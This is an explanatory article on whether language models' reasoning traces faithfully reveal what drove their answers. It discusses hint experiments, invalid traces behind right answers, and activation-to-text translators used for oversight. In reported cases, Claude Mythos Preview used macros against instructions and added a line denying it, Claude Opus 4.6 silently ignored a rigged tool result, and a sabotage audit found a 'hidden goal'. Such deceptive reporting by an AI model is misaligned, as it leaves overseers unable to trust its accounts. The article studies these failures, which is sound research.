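The last column corrects the published rates because the researchers seem to have asked "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" every time, even when Einstein was still on the list. The question makes no sense in those cases, so the published rates are too low. With plausible reasons, R1's explanations may have been accurate up to 63% of the time instead of 35%. The correction hardly matters for extreme reasons, which almost never appeared in the explanations.

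Changing the trace changes the answer, so the trace plays some part in producing it. But the researchers inserted something close to an order, which is easy for a model to follow. An ordinary step in a calculation may have much less influence. The experiment also can't show that an unedited trace contains everything that affected the answer.

In this experiment, the raw trace plainly showed the inserted reason that caused the answer, but the models' later explanations usually left it out. One model instead explained that Einstein "overshadows other scientists". This favours reading the trace over asking for a later explanation when an overseer wants to know what caused an answer.

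### Right answers with invalid traces

A trace can help produce an answer without being a correct argument for it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial school problems in which a program can check every step. Two of them, Palod and Kambhampati, also worked on the exam experiment described earlier.

In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The question is how many organs there are in a marsh. The model first has to add the 21 glands and 18 ilea. If it adds the number of manatees to the ilea instead, the final answer is still right, because there are also 21 glands per manatee. But the step is wrong, since manatees aren't organs, and the checking program would mark the trace as invalid.

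The researchers trained a small language model on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They then gave it 4,096 new problems at each difficulty level, including levels harder than any it had trained on.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
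| Right answers whose invalid trace looked sound (calculated) | 0.5% | 5.9% | 16.2% |

On the hardest problems, 750 of the 2,376 right answers had invalid traces. Nearly half of those traces were so badly formed that the program couldn't read them, and a person might have noticed that something was wrong. But 384 had the right form and correct arithmetic, so an overseer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Almost all of these used the wrong quantity in some step, as with the manatees in the example.

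An overseer who rejected every answer with an invalid trace would lose almost a third of the right answers at this level. She couldn't use the 31.6% figure to judge how far to trust an answer with a sound-looking trace, because that depends on how many such traces end in wrong answers.

The figure would probably be lower with ordinary numbers. The arithmetic in these problems uses only the numbers 0 to 22, returning to 0 after 22, so a faulty step can easily give the right number by coincidence. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time.

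The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, they scrambled the first 30% of the sentences into strings like "='s Man. 21. w 18; 3 +eum Def". The model trained on these never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any trace. So text that no person could follow seems to have helped the model. But the rest of each trace was intact, and the scrambled part still contained the right numbers and names.

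Another model learned from traces taken from different problems. At the difficulty levels it had trained on, it answered 82% of problems correctly, while the model without traces answered 88% correctly, so the mismatched traces probably did not help it reach its answers.

Puduppully and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, and they say that extrapolating directly to the most capable systems would be unwarranted. They didn't measure faithfulness, and an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. They warn more narrowly that traces which are reliable on familiar problems may become unreliable on harder ones, even when training didn't reward hiding anything.

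### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Even if the trace includes every step that influenced the answer, the reader still has to recognise those steps. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) with 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person answered 50 questions about traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems.

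To find out which steps mattered, the researchers removed one sentence from a trace and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, the removed sentence had influenced the original. Participants saw the later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the one whose removal would change the later sentence. As a hint, they also saw what the model wrote after the removal.

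Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better, and neither did people who spent longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the answer they agreed on was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

People scored 37.8% on R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. The average advantage of four points over chance might have disappeared or grown with a different selection of questions.

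One question shows why the task is so hard. The problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reasonable person would pick the earlier step that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

This makes sense because the test measures what made the model write a particular sentence next, which can be quite different from what supports the conclusion. The 60 metres are also in the original problem, so the model can still find them after the restatement is removed. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, the model starts a different sentence ("So first, maybe I should find..."), but it could easily go on to reach the same answer.

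Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take reasoning text at face value as an explanation of what the model did. Their results support this for individual sentences. Nobody had to judge an answer, so the study didn't test whether people can use the text to check the maths.

### Judging an answer and judging a system

An unfaithful trace can still help an overseer check an answer. Suppose R1 had chosen option A for the exam integral only because someone hinted at it, and had then written the same derivation. The derivation would still prove that A is right. Fok and Weld argued that what matters for a single decision is whether the person can verify it.

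This reply works best when the argument settles the question by itself. A case for hiring someone, or for a diagnosis, usually doesn't, because every statement in it can be true while the selection is one-sided. If a model favoured a candidate because of a remark in the prompt and then listed only the candidate's strengths, the overseer could confirm every strength and still make a bad decision. In such cases, an unfaithful trace is a problem even if the overseer only wants to judge the answer, because the overseer doesn't know what the model left out or why.

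Knowing that the reasoning is valid helps even less when someone has to judge the system. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Someone checking the sum should accept the answer, but that check would never reveal the discrepancy, which is a serious fault to anyone deciding whether the system reports its tools' results accurately.

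The reason a model got one answer right also affects whether it will get the next one right. A model that follows the professor's hint will be right only when the hint is. An overseer approving a single answer can ignore this, but a hospital or company about to rely on the system for a year has to take it into account.

Worrying text in a trace can be strong evidence of a problem, as in the sabotage audit described earlier, where a model's reasoning mentioned a "hidden goal". A clean trace is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a hidden influence affects 10% of answers and the trace reveals it in 30% of those cases. A clean trace should then lower an overseer's estimate that the answer was affected only from 10% to about 7%. Developers also use AI models to check traces for problems, but these models can't find an influence that left no sign in the trace.

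### Summaries in place of traces

Users of the big commercial models usually see a summary of the reasoning trace. The trace may leave out something that influenced the answer, and the summary may leave out more. If 40% of traces mention a hint and summaries include half of those mentions, the overseer learns about the hint 20% of the time.

Hint tests normally score the trace, so a good score doesn't apply to the summary. Outside researchers can't easily compare the two in closed models, because the traces aren't public. Hao and colleagues left out closed models for this reason.

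A summary can also make reasoning look more or less valid than it was. The summary of R1's integral trace added a false statement to a sound argument. A summarising model could also replace a muddled step with a clean one that the original model never took, which would make the summary easier to read but worse evidence about the system.

### Translating internal activity into text

If the trace leaves things out, researchers can try to read the network's internal activity instead. Anthropic's interpretability team now considers this more urgent because more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its written reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder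 to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method for turning internal activity into ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first gets h, a list of numbers from inside the network at one point in a text, and writes a description, z. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training makes the reconstruction error as small as possible on average:

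‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. If the second copy can recover the numbers from the description, the description must carry much of the information in them. The finished translators recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

Some translations contained things the models hadn't written. In one training task, the instructions told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason for the line, but the translation described it as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plainer account of the method, calls this cheating.

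In another case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a formula elsewhere in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model answered 42 without mentioning the reward, but the translation did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, converted both versions back into numbers, and used the difference to adjust the network's activity. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This suggests the translation had picked up something that affected the answer. A hint test can't show this about a trace that doesn't mention the hint.

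But the translations also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the translator named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in the text. They could establish this only for claims that they could check against the text. There is no similar way to check a claim that a model suspected it was taking a test.

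A good reconstruction doesn't prove that a translation is true, either. Before the main training, the translator learns from Claude's guesses about what the activity might represent. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when researchers replaced those guesses with implausible ones for a small open model, the translator reconstructed the activity almost as well, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two copies had apparently learned to pass on the information in sentences without using their ordinary meaning.

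That is a serious objection to trusting the sentences on their own, but it is less serious when researchers confirm them by other means. In the rigged-tool case, the translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that number instead of the tool's result. A separate method that traces influences through the network supported this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the translations to suggest explanations that researchers then test.
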